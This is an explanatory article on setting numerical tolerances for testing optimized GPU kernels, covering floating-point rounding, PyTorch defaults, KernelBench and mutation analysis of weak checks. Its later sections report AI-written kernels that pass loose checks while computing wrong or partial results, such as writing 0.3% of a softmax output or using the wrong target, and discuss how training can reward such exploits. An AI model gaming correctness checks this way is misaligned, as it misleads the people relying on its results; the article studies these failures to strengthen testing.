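# Setting numerical tolerances for checking optimized GPU kernels against reference outputs

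## Why a correct kernel's output differs from its reference

A GPU kernel is a program that runs on a graphics processing unit (GPU), where thousands of threads work at the same time. It performs one operation, such as a matrix multiplication, or several fused operations. Training and running a neural network consists largely of calls to such kernels, so engineers rewrite the important ones for speed. They test a rewritten kernel by running it and a reference, a trusted implementation of the same operation, on the same inputs and comparing the outputs. The reference is usually a few lines of PyTorch, a widely used neural network library.

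Most GPU kernels use floating-point numbers, and almost every floating-point operation rounds its result. An optimized kernel and its reference do the same mathematics in different steps, so they round different intermediate values. Their outputs then differ in the last digits or, in the low-precision formats common in AI, by a percent or more. A correct kernel that used only integers would match its reference bit for bit, but a test of a floating-point kernel has to allow some difference, and someone has to choose how much.

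### What optimization changes

Each element of a matrix product is a dot product, a long sum of pairwise products. The mathematical definition doesn't specify the order of the additions, and much of writing a fast kernel consists of choosing an order that runs quickly.

Tiling cuts the matrices into blocks that fit into the chip's fast memory, so the kernel adds up products one block at a time. In a parallel reduction, many threads each add part of a long sum and then combine their partial sums. Split-K applies this method to the dot products in a matrix multiplication. Fusion merges consecutive operations, such as a matrix multiplication and the activation function after it, into one kernel. The intermediate result then stays on the chip, which avoids the rounding that storing it in memory in a 16-bit format would cause. Fused multiply-add (FMA) instructions compute x × y + z in one step,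 and tensor cores, specialized circuits on recent GPUs, multiply small matrix blocks in a single instruction.

After such changes, the fast code looks little like the reference, so reading the two side by side tells you very little about whether it is correct. Comparing outputs works for any kernel, however it is implemented.

### Floating-point formats and rounding

A floating-point format stores a number as a sign, a significand with a fixed number of binary digits, and an exponent that places the binary point. Significand bits determine precision and exponent bits determine range. The significand bit counts below include the leading 1, which the format does not store.

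| Format | Exponent bits | Significand bits (p) | Unit roundoff (u) | Largest finite value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fp32 | 8 | 24 | 2^-24 ≈ 0.00000006 | 3.40 × 10^38 |
| TF32 | 8 | 11 | 2^-11 ≈ 0.0005 | 3.40 × 10^38 |
| fp16 | 5 | 11 | 2^-11 ≈ 0.0005 | 65,504 |
| bf16 | 8 | 8 | 2^-8 ≈ 0.004 | 3.39 × 10^38 |
| fp8 E4M3 | 4 | 4 | 2^-4 ≈ 0.06 | 448 |
| fp8 E5M2 | 5 | 3 | 2^-3 ≈ 0.13 | 57,344 |

Two of the columns need definitions, which Boldo, Jeannerod and colleagues (2023), in *Floating-point arithmetic*, give in a form that fits all six formats. The spacing, or ulp (unit in the last place), is the gap between neighbouring numbers in the format. Leaving aside the very smallest numbers, the spacing at x is

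spacing(x) = 2^(⌊log₂|x|⌋ − p + 1),

which doubles at every power of two. In bf16 it is about 0.008 just above 1 and already 2 just above 256. Further out, as Higham (2020), in *What Is Bfloat16 Arithmetic?*, points out, 65,280, 65,536 and 66,048 are consecutive bf16 numbers.

Rounding to nearest replaces an exact result with the closest number in the format, usually breaking ties by choosing the number with the even significand. The error is therefore at most half the spacing between adjacent numbers, and the relative error is at most u = 2^-p, the unit roundoff. The relative error can come close to u only for results just above a power of two, and its maximum falls to about half of u just below the next power of two.

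TF32 is easy to overlook because no tensor has that type. It is a mode of NVIDIA's tensor cores in which data is stored in fp32 and the hardware reduces the precision of the inputs just before multiplying them. A kernel that reads and writes fp32 may therefore round its inputs with a unit roundoff 8,192 times that of fp32.

*FP8 Formats for Deep Learning* (Micikevicius, Stosic and colleagues, 2022) introduced the fp8 formats and recommends E4M3 for weights and activations and E5M2 for gradients. E4M3 has no code for infinity, and implementations differ in how they handle values above 448, its largest finite value. *Golden Ruler* (2026), a catalogue of test values for number formats, records that the input 1,000 becomes 448 under one convention and NaN ("not a number") under another. The specification permits both, so two correct kernels can differ in a way that no numerical tolerance covers.

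### Why the order of a sum matters

Adding 256, 1, 1 and 1 in bf16, rounding after every addition, cannot give the exact sum of 259, because the only bf16 values between 256 and 512 are even integers.

- From left to right, 256 + 1 gives 257, which lies halfway between 256 and 258 and rounds to 256. The same thing happens twice more, and the result is 256.
- In pairs, (256 + 1) + (1 + 1) becomes 256 + 2, and the result is 258.
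- From right to left, the three ones add up to 3, and 3 + 256 gives 259, which lies halfway between 258 and 260 and rounds to 260.

Floating-point addition is not associative, so (a + b) + c and a + (b + c) can differ even when every addition is correctly rounded. This also happens in more precise formats, with smaller effects. NVIDIA's white paper *Floating Point and IEEE 754 Compliance for NVIDIA GPUs* gives an example of three fp32 numbers whose sum changes in the last bit when the parentheses move, although both versions comply with IEEE 754, the standard for floating-point arithmetic. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* gives a more extreme example, a list of eight numbers whose exact sum is zero. Summing the list after each of 10,000 shuffles produced 102 different results, all close to zero.

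A simple loop sums sequentially, adding each number to a running total. A tree sum adds neighbours in pairs, then adds the pair sums in pairs, and so on. With 1,024 ones in bf16, the sequential total stops at 256 because 256 + 1 rounds back to 256. The tree's partial sums are 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 1,024, all of them exact. Each number goes through only ten additions in the tree, compared with up to 1,023 in the loop, so rounding errors have fewer chances to build up. This is one reason a parallel kernel can be more accurate than a plain loop.

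GPU reductions usually combine the two patterns. *Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility for HPC and deep learning applications* (Shanmugavelu, Taillefumier and colleagues, 2024) describes code in which each block of threads repeatedly halves its data, adding one half to the other, until one number remains. A further step then adds up the blocks' results. The grouping of the additions depends on the block size, so changing only the number of threads per block can change the output.

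A kernel can still produce the same output on every run. Thinking Machines multiplied the same two bf16 matrices on a GPU a thousand times and got identical bits each time. When they multiplied one row of a matrix alone and then as part of a batch of 2,048 rows, the results for that row differed by up to 1,669.25. Each output adds 4,096 products whose absolute values total about two billion, so the difference is less than one millionth of that total. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) attributes such differences to the software that selects kernels, which may choose a different tile size or split the sum differently when the batch size changes. Cankaya's repeated runs agreed exactly when the hardware model, software versions, batch size and a few other settings were fixed, except with kernels that used atomic additions, where threads add to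 a shared total in whatever order they finish.

For most kernels, the difference from the reference comes from the order in which each program performs its operations. The difference is the same every time the test runs on the same input, so averaging repeated runs will not remove it.

### Differences that come from the hardware

A fused multiply-add (FMA) rounds once, while a separate multiplication and addition round twice. In an fp32 example from NVIDIA's white paper, the exact value of x × x + y is 2^-46. An FMA returns that value, but separate operations return 0. The compiler often determines whether a kernel uses an FMA.

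Tensor cores differ further from ordinary floating-point arithmetic. On NVIDIA's A100, according to Cankaya, one step with bf16 inputs adds eight products to the running sum. The circuit shifts the terms to a common exponent, cuts off the bits that fall outside a fixed window, and truncates the total to fp32 instead of rounding to nearest. Other GPU generations group the products differently. Exponentials, reciprocals and reciprocal square roots add another small error, because fast hardware units approximate them and can be up to two spacings from the correctly rounded value.

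Cankaya wrote a CPU program that reproduces all of this, bit for bit, for a 4-billion-parameter language model. A program can therefore match a known kernel exactly by copying its every step, but exact agreement is not a useful test for a new kernel, which is meant to take different steps.

### Mixed precision

The four-number example did all its arithmetic in bf16, but kernels rarely do. They usually use mixed precision, which means they read inputs in a small format, keep the running sum in an fp32 variable called the accumulator, and round the finished sum to the small format when they store the output. Micikevicius and colleagues expect the same of fp8, with conversion back to 8 bits as an optional last step.

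An fp32 accumulator removes the disagreement in the example, because it holds exactly 259 in any accumulation order and the store rounds that to 260. But the store can also magnify a difference. If, on some other input, one kernel's accumulator ends at 259 and another's ends at the next fp32 number below, about 0.00003 less, the stored bf16 outputs are 260 and 258. The harmless discrepancy in the accumulator has become one full bf16 spacing, close to 1% of the value, and a check that compares only the stored outputs has to tolerate it.

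Whether a difference is legitimate depends on where the kernel is supposed to round. *Beyond atol and rtol* (Shi, 2026) uses the term "precision plan" for a statement of which values a kernel may round, where, and to which format. The plan leaves the programmer free to choose the order and grouping of every sum, the tile sizes, and whether to use FMA, but not to add other roundings. For example, a split-K kernel that stores its partial sums in bf16 performs roundings that a kernel with fp32 partial sums does not, and Shi counts it as correct only if the plan allows them.

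### False alarms and false passes

A tolerance can cause false alarms, where the check rejects a correct kernel, or false passes, where it accepts a wrong one. Widening the tolerance reduces false alarms but increases false passes.

The four-number sum shows how the two conflict. Suppose the reference returns 260. If the precision plan permits a bf16 accumulator, a correct kernel may return 256, so the tolerance must be at least 4. But a faulty kernel that never adds the three ones also returns 256 and passes. If the plan requires an fp32 accumulator, every correct kernel returns 260 on this input, so the tester can lower the tolerance to 1 and catch even a kernel that drops a single term and returns 258.

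A false alarm sends an engineer looking for a bug that does not exist, or tempts them to loosen the test. Shanmugavelu and colleagues shuffled lists of a million random 64-bit numbers and found that the sum changed by as much as 4 × 10^-13, while some tests in CP2K, a quantum-chemistry program, allow differences of only 10^-14 in quantities such as energy. The researchers also warn that this kind of variation can mask real errors when a test only checks whether the difference is below a threshold. NVIDIA also cautions that a difference between GPU and CPU results does not by itself show that the GPU is wrong.

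The trade-off between missed faults and false alarms matters more when an AI system writes the kernel. *KernelBench* (Ouyang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) gives language models 250 tasks, each a PyTorch program for which the model has to write a faster equivalent, and compares the outputs on five random inputs. A task counts towards the score only if the kernel passes that comparison and runs more than p times as fast as PyTorch, where p is adjustable. The paper suggests values of p below 1 for training, where the result of the check becomes part of the reward. An engineer who notices a fault will normally fix it even if the test would have missed it, but a search or training process that optimizes the score selects only for the score. Leaving out part of a computation saves time, so a fault that stays within the tolerance on the test inputs can raise the score, and a process that tries thousands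 of candidates has a good chance of finding one. If the check instead rejects a correct kernel because it adds in an unusual but faster order, the kernel gets no reward, and training steers the model away from a legitimate optimization.

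## The allclose test and where its constants come from

Most projects decide whether a kernel's output is close enough with one inequality:

|output − reference| ≤ atol + rtol × |reference|

The kernel passes only if every element of the output satisfies the inequality, where atol is the absolute tolerance and rtol is the relative tolerance. The test is usually called allclose, which is also the name of a PyTorch function that returns true or false. Another PyTorch function, assert_close, applies the same inequality and reports how many elements failed and by how much.

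### What the two terms do

The relative term scales with the reference value because the spacing between floating-point numbers grows with their size. If the reference is exactly 0, the relative term is also 0, so without an absolute term only an output of exactly 0 would pass. A correct kernel that adds the same terms in a different order may return 10^-8. The absolute term sets a minimum allowance for such differences near zero.

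The two terms are equal when |reference| = atol/rtol. Below that magnitude atol contributes more, and above it rtol does. With the bf16 defaults in PyTorch's *torch.testing* documentation, rtol = 0.016 and atol = 0.00001, the crossover is at 0.000625. One element on each side of it shows the difference:

- The reference is 260, as in the four-number sum of the previous section. The allowance is 0.00001 + 0.016 × 260, or about 4.16. Neighbouring bf16 numbers are 2 apart at this magnitude, so 256, 258, 260, 262 and 264 all pass. The faulty kernel that never adds the three ones returns 256 and passes too.
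- The reference is 0.0001. The allowance is 0.00001 + 0.0000016, which is 11.6% of the reference. An output of 0.00011 passes and an output of 0 fails. The allowance covers about 24 bf16 spacings on either side, compared with two at 260.

Raising atol to 0.01 increases the large element's allowance only from 4.16 to 4.17, but the small element now passes with any output from about −0.01 to 0.01, including 0. *Measuring the Checker* (Du, Luu et al., 2026) describes a softmax test in which a kernel that returns only zeros passes for this reason.

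The inequality is asymmetric because rtol multiplies the reference, not the output. With rtol = 0.01 and atol = 0, an output of 99 passes against a reference of 100, where the allowance is 1, but an output of 100 fails against a reference of 99, where the allowance is 0.99. The asymmetry is useful because a huge wrong output does not increase the allowance. It also means that passing the two tensors in the wrong order runs a slightly different test.

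### NaN, infinity and mismatched formats

If the reference is infinite, the right-hand side of the inequality is infinite too, so any finite output would satisfy the inequality. PyTorch therefore counts an infinite value as close only to an infinity of the same sign.

Comparisons with NaN are always false, so a NaN output fails the inequality as written. But a hand-written check that rejects an element when its error is greater than the tolerance will accept NaN, because that comparison is also false. assert_close rejects NaN even where the reference is also NaN, unless the tester sets equal_nan=True. The older function assert_allclose, which PyTorch has deprecated, accepted NaN by default where the reference was also NaN. *HPCAgent-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that optimize code, requires NaNs and infinities to appear at the same positions in both outputs. This rule allows operations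 to return NaN where they legitimately should, and still catches a kernel that returns NaN anywhere else.

Before comparing values, assert_close also checks that the two tensors have the same shape, number format and device, so it rejects a bf16 output against an fp32 reference however close the values are. If the tester switches off the format check, PyTorch converts both tensors to a common format and uses the larger of the two formats' default tolerances.

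### PyTorch's default tolerances

A tester who gives no tolerances gets PyTorch's defaults, which depend on the number format:

| Format | rtol | atol | rtol in unit roundoffs | Magnitude at which the terms are equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bf16 | 1.6 × 10^-2 | 10^-5 | 4.1 | 0.000625 |
| fp16 | 10^-3 | 10^-5 | 2.0 | 0.01 |
| fp32 | 1.3 × 10^-6 | 10^-5 | 21.8 | 7.7 |
| fp64 | 10^-7 | 10^-7 | about 900 million | 1 |

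The bf16 value is close to 2^-6, or four times the unit roundoff of 2^-8, but this multiple is not the same for every value in the table. In a blog post that computes these ratios, drisspg (2025) tried to derive the numbers from rounding error and found no better explanation for the exact values than "vibes".

The absolute tolerance is the same in bf16, fp16 and fp32, although fp32 is 65,536 times as precise as bf16. In fp32, it adds more to the allowed error than the relative tolerance does whenever the reference value is between −7.7 and 7.7, as most outputs of a typical neural network layer are. For a reference value of 1, the total allowed error is nearly nine times what the relative tolerance alone would give.

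The default tolerances for the 16-bit formats allow for a few roundings. Suppose a kernel and its reference compute almost the same value and both store it in bf16. Each store can move the value by up to one unit roundoff, so the stored results can differ by two. The default bf16 rtol of four unit roundoffs allows for about two more roundings, for example when the reference also stores an intermediate result in bf16. The fp16 default does not allow for these extra roundings.

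A long sum involves far more roundings. The bf16 loop that stopped at 256 while adding 1,024 ones was off by 75%, but the default rtol allows only 1.6%. A bf16 kernel with an fp32 accumulator can add thousands of terms before the accumulated error approaches one bf16 unit roundoff, provided the terms don't largely cancel. The bf16 default is therefore adequate for many long sums, but only because the kernels accumulate them in a more precise format than bf16.

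An fp32 kernel has no such margin. In *KernelBench-Verified*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) estimate the error of a parallel sum as the unit roundoff times the square root of the number of terms. For a million terms, they get 1.2 × 10^-4, roughly 90 times the default fp32 rtol. They used 2^-23 (1.19 × 10^-7) as the unit roundoff. The correct value, 2^-24, halves the estimate but still leaves it far above the default. With the correct value, the default rtol alone covers a sum of about 475 positive terms.

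In Shi's tests of Liger-Kernel, a library of training kernels for language models, the default tolerances rejected 24% of correct runs. This often happened because the low-precision PyTorch reference was less accurate than the kernel.

### What KernelBench uses

Published accounts of KernelBench's tolerance differ by a factor of 100. Zhang and colleagues gave the default as 10^-4 in July 2026, while Du and colleagues treated 10^-2 as the official setting in September 2026. *MultiKernelBench* (2025), a similar benchmark for several hardware platforms, set both atol and rtol to 10^-2 in July 2025, citing prior work.

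Most of the disagreement comes from comparing values across different versions and precisions. Shi cites the KernelBench code as of 5 March 2026, in which the function get_tolerance_for_precision sets the tolerance by number format. For fp16 and bf16 it is 10^-2. The 10^-4 that Zhang and colleagues report applies to fp32, the format they test.

A uniform 10^-2 appears to be the older setting. *KernelBench v0.1*, the Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's announcement of a revised task set, reports that the AI evaluation organisation METR had earlier dropped 43 tasks, partly because some outputs fell within a "noise floor" of 10^-2. The switch to separate values therefore probably came between July 2025 and March 2026. This affects how to read Du and colleagues' measurements of missed faults in fp32 kernels, which describe a check 100 times looser than the later fp32 default.

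When the Stanford lab revised the tasks, it repaired operations whose outputs had collapsed to nearly zero, aiming for outputs within the range that "our tolerances assume". This makes a fixed tolerance more meaningful on the benchmark, but an engineer testing a production kernel can't change the operation to suit the test.

The choice between 10^-3 and 10^-4 also changes the results. Zhang and colleagues scored the same generated fp32 kernels at both tolerances. On single-operation tasks, the share solved under the tighter tolerance fell from 99% to 83% for GPT-5.5 and from 96% to 72% for Kimi K2.6, while Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed at 83%. The average speed of GPT-5.5's accepted kernels rose from 0.90 to 1.25 times PyTorch's, because the tighter check excluded slow kernels with long sums.

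Zhang and colleagues chose 10^-3 because they considered 10^-4 suitable for comparing two PyTorch programs that add in the same order but too strict for kernels that reorder their sums. Their error estimate supports this for very long sums. The pass rates alone do not show that every kernel rejected at 10^-4 was correct, since a kernel could also fail by rounding where its precision plan forbids it.

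### Values in other projects

Some projects use far larger tolerances. Liger-Kernel's bf16 test for SwiGLU, a common building block of language models, sets atol to 10^4, according to Shi. AMD's kernel library aiter has used atol = 100 in its tests for mixture-of-experts layers. A proposal on its issue tracker would replace that constant with a value derived from the number formats and the length of the sum.

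An absolute tolerance is meaningful only relative to the size of the outputs. Setting atol = 10^4 permits an error of 1% when outputs are around one million, but accepts almost anything when they are around 1. Readers can't tell from the constant alone what output size its author assumed, and it stays in the file when someone changes the test's inputs.

DeepSpeed, Microsoft's library for training and running large models, uses one pair of tolerances for each format. In Qodo's copy of the test code, these are 0.03 and 0.002 for fp16 and 0.48 and 0.032 for bf16. A comment justifies the larger bf16 values by the format's lower precision. Both are 16 times the fp16 values, but bf16's unit roundoff is only eight times that of fp16, so the difference in precision doesn't account for the remaining factor of two.

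PyTorch's table has no row for fp8, and formats without a row get a tolerance of zero, so testers have to find a tolerance elsewhere. In the PyTorch forum thread *[ROCm][CI] fp8 acceptable accuracy threshold*, a developer asks why one fp8 test uses rtol = 0.05 and atol = 0.07. The answer, given after an internal discussion, is that 0.05 is normal for fp8.

*Operator-Aware Mixed-Precision Tolerance Calibration for Tensor Kernels* (Sarkar, 2026) describes thresholds in kernel tests as hand-picked, copied from test to test and rarely revisited. Copying a tolerance is risky even between two parts of the same model. In *MKEvolve* (2026), a system in which AI agents write kernels, an atol of 10^-3 rejected every correct output for an attention block, while 10^-2 was usable but missed two of five bugs. For a feed-forward block, 10^-2 rejected every correct output, and the only usable setting, 10^-1,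 missed two of six bugs.

### A bug behind a tolerance of 0.5

vLLM, a widely used program for serving language models, includes kernels for Mamba2, a type of layer that carries a running state along a sequence. The kernels pack several sequences together and process them in fixed-size chunks. A wrong memory offset corrupted the output whenever a sequence with an initial state began inside a chunk longer than one tile. For most chunk sizes, the existing test used atol = rtol = 0.5. The fix, which vLLM merged on 12 August 2025, lowered the tolerance to between 0.005 and 0.01, depending on sequence length.

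Gaps in the original test's coverage probably did at least as much to hide the bug as its loose tolerance of 0.5. The test compared only one output head and one channel, and it had no bf16 case for packed sequences. In Shi's replay of the bug, the original test's tolerances detected the fault in 75 of 80 runs. A tolerance of 0.01 also detected it 75 times, in a set of 120 runs that included bf16.

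The tighter test did not catch every error. A second fault in the same code applied the wrong decay to the initial state when a sequence started in one chunk and continued into the next. vLLM merged the fix on 8 September 2025. When Shi replayed this fault, a test with atol = rtol = 0.01 detected 51 cases but also rejected 35 runs of the corrected kernel.

### Why tolerances get looser

To see how these constants change, Shi searched the commit histories of 11 open-source kernel libraries, including vLLM, FlashAttention and Liger-Kernel, up to 1 October 2026. A program looked for changes to atol, rtol or cosine-similarity thresholds in test code and found 247 candidate commits. It classified 125 as loosening a check and 70 as tightening one, with 13 in both groups. The other 65 only replaced a number with a formula.

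The program made mistakes, so Shi compared a random sample of 40 reported loosenings and 40 reported tightenings with the code changes. Of these, 35 loosenings and 25 tightenings were genuine. Applying those rates to the full counts gives about 109 loosenings and 44 tightenings, or 2.5 to 1. With so small a sample, the true ratio could be anywhere from about 2 to a little over 3.

The count includes justified changes, such as a larger tolerance for a newly supported format, so it doesn't measure how many tests became too weak. Most current bf16 relative tolerances are stricter than PyTorch's default of 0.016. Of the 397 written as numbers in the libraries' test code, 178 (45%) are at or above that default.

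Developers loosen tolerances more often than they tighten them because a tolerance that is too tight makes a test fail, which blocks someone's work until they respond. If the tolerance is too loose, the test passes and nobody has a reason to look at it. New GPUs, compilers and input shapes keep producing larger legitimate differences, and each can force developers to raise the tolerance. They usually tighten it only when something else prompts them, such as the discovery of the vLLM bug.

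Raising a tolerance is also much less work than finding the cause of a failure. Zhan, Hu and colleagues note that developers struggle to tell acceptable rounding error from an implementation bug once an output exceeds its threshold. Two commits to PyTorch's benchmark suite raised tolerances without confirming the cause. In *fix two accuracy regression*, the developer could not reproduce two failures from a nightly run, had no effective way to trace them to a particular change, and raised the tolerance so that the tests would pass. In *raise tolerance for cspdarknet*, an unreliable test began to fail consistently after a change that altered the loop order in generated code. The developer judged that the cause was "probably" a small numerical difference and raised the tolerance. That diagnosis is plausible, but the new tolerance will also accept any real error of the same size.

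## How loose tolerances accept wrong and constant outputs

A kernel can pass the allclose test without computing anything. If every reference value is close enough to some number c, a kernel that writes c to every output element passes, and it runs much faster than one that performs the computation. Whether such a constant exists depends only on the reference values and the absolute and relative tolerances, so a tester can check for one before seeing any kernel.

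### When a constant passes

Write r_i for the reference value of element i. A constant c passes if

|c − r_i| ≤ atol + rtol × |r_i| for every i.

For an output of all zeros, the left-hand side is |r_i|. If rtol is below 1, the condition becomes

|r_i| ≤ atol / (1 − rtol) for every i.

With atol = rtol = 10^-2, an all-zero output passes if no reference value exceeds 0.0101 in magnitude. When rtol is small, this limit on the reference values is almost exactly atol. With the tolerance of 0.5 in vLLM's old Mamba2 test, the limit is 1. If rtol is 1 or more, an all-zero output passes against any finite reference.

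Larger outputs can also be vulnerable if they vary too little. If the reference values are all positive and range from r_min to r_max, some constant passes exactly when

r_max − r_min ≤ 2 × atol + rtol × (r_max + r_min).

With a tolerance of 10^-2, for example, a kernel that always outputs 0.5 passes if all the reference values are between 0.486 and 0.514. Averages over many random numbers easily stay within that range.

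### Softmax outputs smaller than the tolerance

Softmax exponentiates each number in a row and divides the results by their sum, so the outputs are positive and sum to 1. One KernelBench task applies it to rows of 393,216 numbers, so the average output is 1/393,216, or about 2.5 × 10^-6, whatever the input. This is the test Du and colleagues describe, in which an output of all zeros passes because an atol of 10^-2 is about four thousand times the average output.

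The task draws its inputs uniformly between 0 and 1, which keeps the largest output near 4 × 10^-6. An all-zero output therefore still passes at tighter, more usual tolerances, including 10^-4, KernelBench's later fp32 setting, and even PyTorch's default atol of 10^-5. Correct kernels could pass with a much smaller tolerance. In tests of correct fp32 GPU kernels against a CPU reference, *MKEvolve* reports a maximum absolute error of about 4 × 10^-9 for softmax.

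The problem grows with row length, because the outputs shrink while atol stays the same. Du and colleagues calculated that the largest relative error that passes at a tolerance of 10^-2 is 0.39 for a 64-element softmax and about 2,500 for one with 393,216 elements. With inputs between 0 and 1, zeros start to pass before the row reaches 200 elements.

Log-softmax, the logarithm of softmax, is much easier to check. For a row of 393,216 elements, its values lie between about −13.4 and −12.4, and a tolerance of 10^-2 allows an error of about 0.14, so any constant output fails, including all zeros. In Du and colleagues' experiments, 28 inserted faults in softmax passed the tolerance check, compared with 9 in log-softmax.

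*How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?* (Agarwal, Garg and Singhal, 2026) checks 60 of KernelBench's single-operation tasks for the same weakness. An output of all zeros passed four of them at the bf16 tolerance of 10^-2 and two at the fp32 tolerance of 10^-4. The four were softmax, two normalizations that divide by the norm of a large set of numbers, and a minimum over many values.

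Two kernels generated during the same study had already benefited from the loose softmax check:

- One kernel applied softmax separately to each stretch of 1,024 elements instead of the whole row. Its rows summed to 384 instead of 1, yet it passed with a score of 1.741 times PyTorch's speed. The researchers treated it as their best result for two days.
- Another kernel wrote only 0.3% of its output, and its rows summed to 0.0026. It scored 283 times PyTorch's speed, which is physically impossible for an operation limited by memory bandwidth, and this prompted the researchers to investigate.

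KernelBench's cheating detector missed both kernels because it looks for calls to library functions, and neither kernel made any. Nobody had trained the model to raise its benchmark score, so such faults can arise even when training doesn't reward exploiting the check.

A tolerance of 10^-4 would have rejected the first kernel, because its outputs average about 10^-3. The same tolerance would still accept zeros, so rejecting one wrong softmax kernel is little evidence that a tolerance is tight enough.

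### A kernel that read uninitialized memory

Wafer, a company that uses AI agents to write kernels, describes a similar failure in its *Case Study* (2026). An agent working on a KernelBench task fused a matrix multiplication, dropout (which randomly zeroes values during training) and a softmax into one kernel for AMD's MI300X GPU. The kernel requested 65,792 bytes of the chip's fast shared memory, 256 more than the hardware limit. AMD's ROCm 6 software launched it anyway, and part of the kernel's working storage was uninitialized memory, which holds whatever earlier programs left there.

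A softmax kernel over 16,384 classes produced garbage output that passed at atol = rtol = 10^-3. Correct values were around 6 × 10^-5, about one sixteenth of the absolute tolerance.

Wafer's engineers noticed the kernel because its reported speedup of 104.89 times looked wrong. The matrix multiplication alone needs about 34 billion multiply-adds, and the reported runtime of 0.020 milliseconds is far too short for the chip to do them in fp32. The kernel passed again when the engineers retested it by hand with their existing defences, but it crashed immediately under ROCm 7, which checks memory requests before launch.

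Wafer then added a check that runs the kernel several times on the same input and requires the outputs to match bit for bit. This catches output that depends on leftover memory, but a kernel that always returns zeros would pass it.

### When the reference itself is constant

In some tasks the constant is the right answer. Zhang and colleagues found three KernelBench tasks whose operations always cancel to zero:

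- Task 23 applies group normalization, which subtracts the mean of each group of values, and then averages the result. The average is zero as long as the layer's learned scale and offset keep their initial values.
- Task 80 reduces each row to its maximum, a single number, and then subtracts the mean of that one-element row. The result is zero, and the GELU activation that follows maps zero to zero.
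- Task 83 caps every value at 0 and then raises everything below 0 to 0, which leaves only zeros.

GPT-5.5 used all three identities to write kernels that return zeros directly, with reported speedups of 71, 34 and 235 times. These kernels are mathematically correct, so no tolerance can separate them from kernels that do the full computation. Zhang and colleagues removed the tasks because the speedups came from analyzing the specification and inflated the model's average.

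To check for others, they ran each of the 250 references with three random seeds under four scalings of the inputs: unchanged, multiplied by 3, multiplied by 0.01, and negated. Only these three gave the same output across the seeds under every scaling. With unchanged inputs alone, more tasks looked constant, mostly deep untrained networks whose outputs were no larger than fp32 rounding noise.

Other tasks have nearly constant outputs. METR's *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering* (2025) filtered out tasks whose outputs were inside the 10^-2 noise floor, barely changed with the random seed, or were too uniform along an axis of the tensor. METR reports removing 45 tasks. The removed patterns included the mean of a softmax, which is always one divided by the number of elements, and the average of a loss over a large input, which depends less on the particular numbers as the input grows.

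The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's revision, which repaired many of these tasks, also enlarged the tensors in the benchmark's simpler tasks so they would run long enough to time reliably. Longer rows make the outputs of a softmax smaller.

Averaging can also hide a wrong calculation. In the revised hinge-loss task, the reference multiplies each prediction in a 32,768 × 32,768 table by its column's target, which is +1 or −1, and averages the resulting loss over the whole table. A kernel by Kimi K2.6 used the row's target instead. It ran 8.3 times as fast as PyTorch and passed under all four of Zhang and colleagues' input scalings at a tolerance of 10^-3. With the standard inputs, both versions average over about a billion random predictions, weighted by the same set of targets, and get a result near 1. Their results typically differ by only about 10^-5, so the kernel would also have passed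 at a tolerance of 10^-4.

### Measuring what a check misses

People usually found these kernels because they were implausibly fast, and a wrong kernel with an ordinary speed would have gone unnoticed. Du and colleagues measured how often checks miss wrong kernels more systematically, using mutation analysis, a method from software testing. The tester creates many mutants, each a copy of a correct program with one small fault inserted, and records whether the check rejects each one. The share of mutants rejected measures the strength of the check.

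The researchers needed source code to alter, because KernelBench's PyTorch references rely on closed NVIDIA libraries. They used a language model to write CUDA versions of 188 tasks, accepting only versions that matched the official reference in an automated comparison. They then altered the code using about 120 rewriting rules, such as replacing a plus sign with a minus or deleting an instruction that makes threads wait for each other. Applying one rule at one place in the code produced one mutant, for a total of 10,303.

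Of these, 1,594 did not compile and 456 duplicated another mutant or were equivalent to the original, which left 8,253. The researchers counted a mutant only if they had a specific input on which it failed and the unaltered kernel passed, and 7,384 qualified. Some of the remaining 869 may compute the same function as the original. Others may have real faults that no comparison of outputs can detect, such as a write to memory that nothing else uses. Counting them would lower every check's score without helping to compare the checks.

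KernelBench's official inputs, with five random seeds and a tolerance of 10^-2, missed 1,248 of the 7,384 faults, or 16.9%. The rate varied widely between types of fault:

| Type of fault | Mutants counted | Missed | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 3,349 | 8.7% | plus becomes minus |
| Indexing | 749 | 14.4% | two axes swapped |
| Semantic | 858 | 14.9% | a different element wins a tie |
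| Boundary | 1,735 | 22.9% | the last partial block skipped |
| Synchronization | 400 | 27.8% | a thread barrier removed |
| Precision | 271 | 78.6% | output rounded through fp16 |

(The rows add up to 7,362, a small discrepancy in the preprint.)

The tolerance causes only some of the misses. Many boundary faults go undetected because the official tensor sizes divide evenly into blocks, so the faulty code for a leftover block never runs. Synchronization faults go undetected when the threads finish in a harmless order. A tighter tolerance does little to catch either type, and detecting them requires different test inputs. On a somewhat larger set of mutants, tightening the fp32 tolerance to 10^-3 raised the detection rate by 4.5 percentage points.

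Whether a check catches other boundary faults depends directly on rtol. If a sum has n positive terms of similar size, leaving one out changes the result by about 1/n, so an rtol of 1% hides the loss of one term once the sum has more than about 100 terms. One of the rules drops the last of 121 values from an average-pooling operation, and the resulting error of 0.83% passes. In a sum of 4,096 such terms, a kernel could skip 40 and still pass.

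One mutation rule largely determines the miss rate for precision faults. It rounds an fp32 kernel's output to fp16 before storing it, and the official check missed 169 of 183 such mutants. The unit roundoff of fp16 is about 0.05%, so an rtol of 1% can't detect the rounding unless the value is too large for fp16. Without this rule, the miss rate for precision faults would be about 50%. The extra rounding is a fault only if the precision plan forbids it.

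The overall miss rate of 16.9% is not the probability that a real bug passes. Arithmetic mutants make up almost half of the total only because the rules for creating them applied in many places. If all six types counted equally, the average miss rate would be 28%. The faults were also single edits to fairly simple code with no tensor-core kernels, and the experiments used one type of GPU. Excluding mutants without a known failing input also lowers the rate. If all 869 mutants were real faults, the check would have missed 25.7% of them.

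Shi found even higher miss rates using different faults in bf16, fp16 and fp32 kernels from three libraries. Four checks with fixed tolerances each detected between 59 and 83 of 124 mutants, missing between a third and just over half.

Du and colleagues also altered 48 complete neural networks, where a fault in one layer is detectable only if its effect survives all the later layers. Of the distinct mutants, including those with no known failing input, 43.0% passed, compared with 25.7% for the simpler tasks. The pass rate ranged widely, from 90% in VGG-19, a long chain of similar layers, to 11% in ResNet-18, which has many normalization layers and branches.

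### Testing a threshold with trivial outputs

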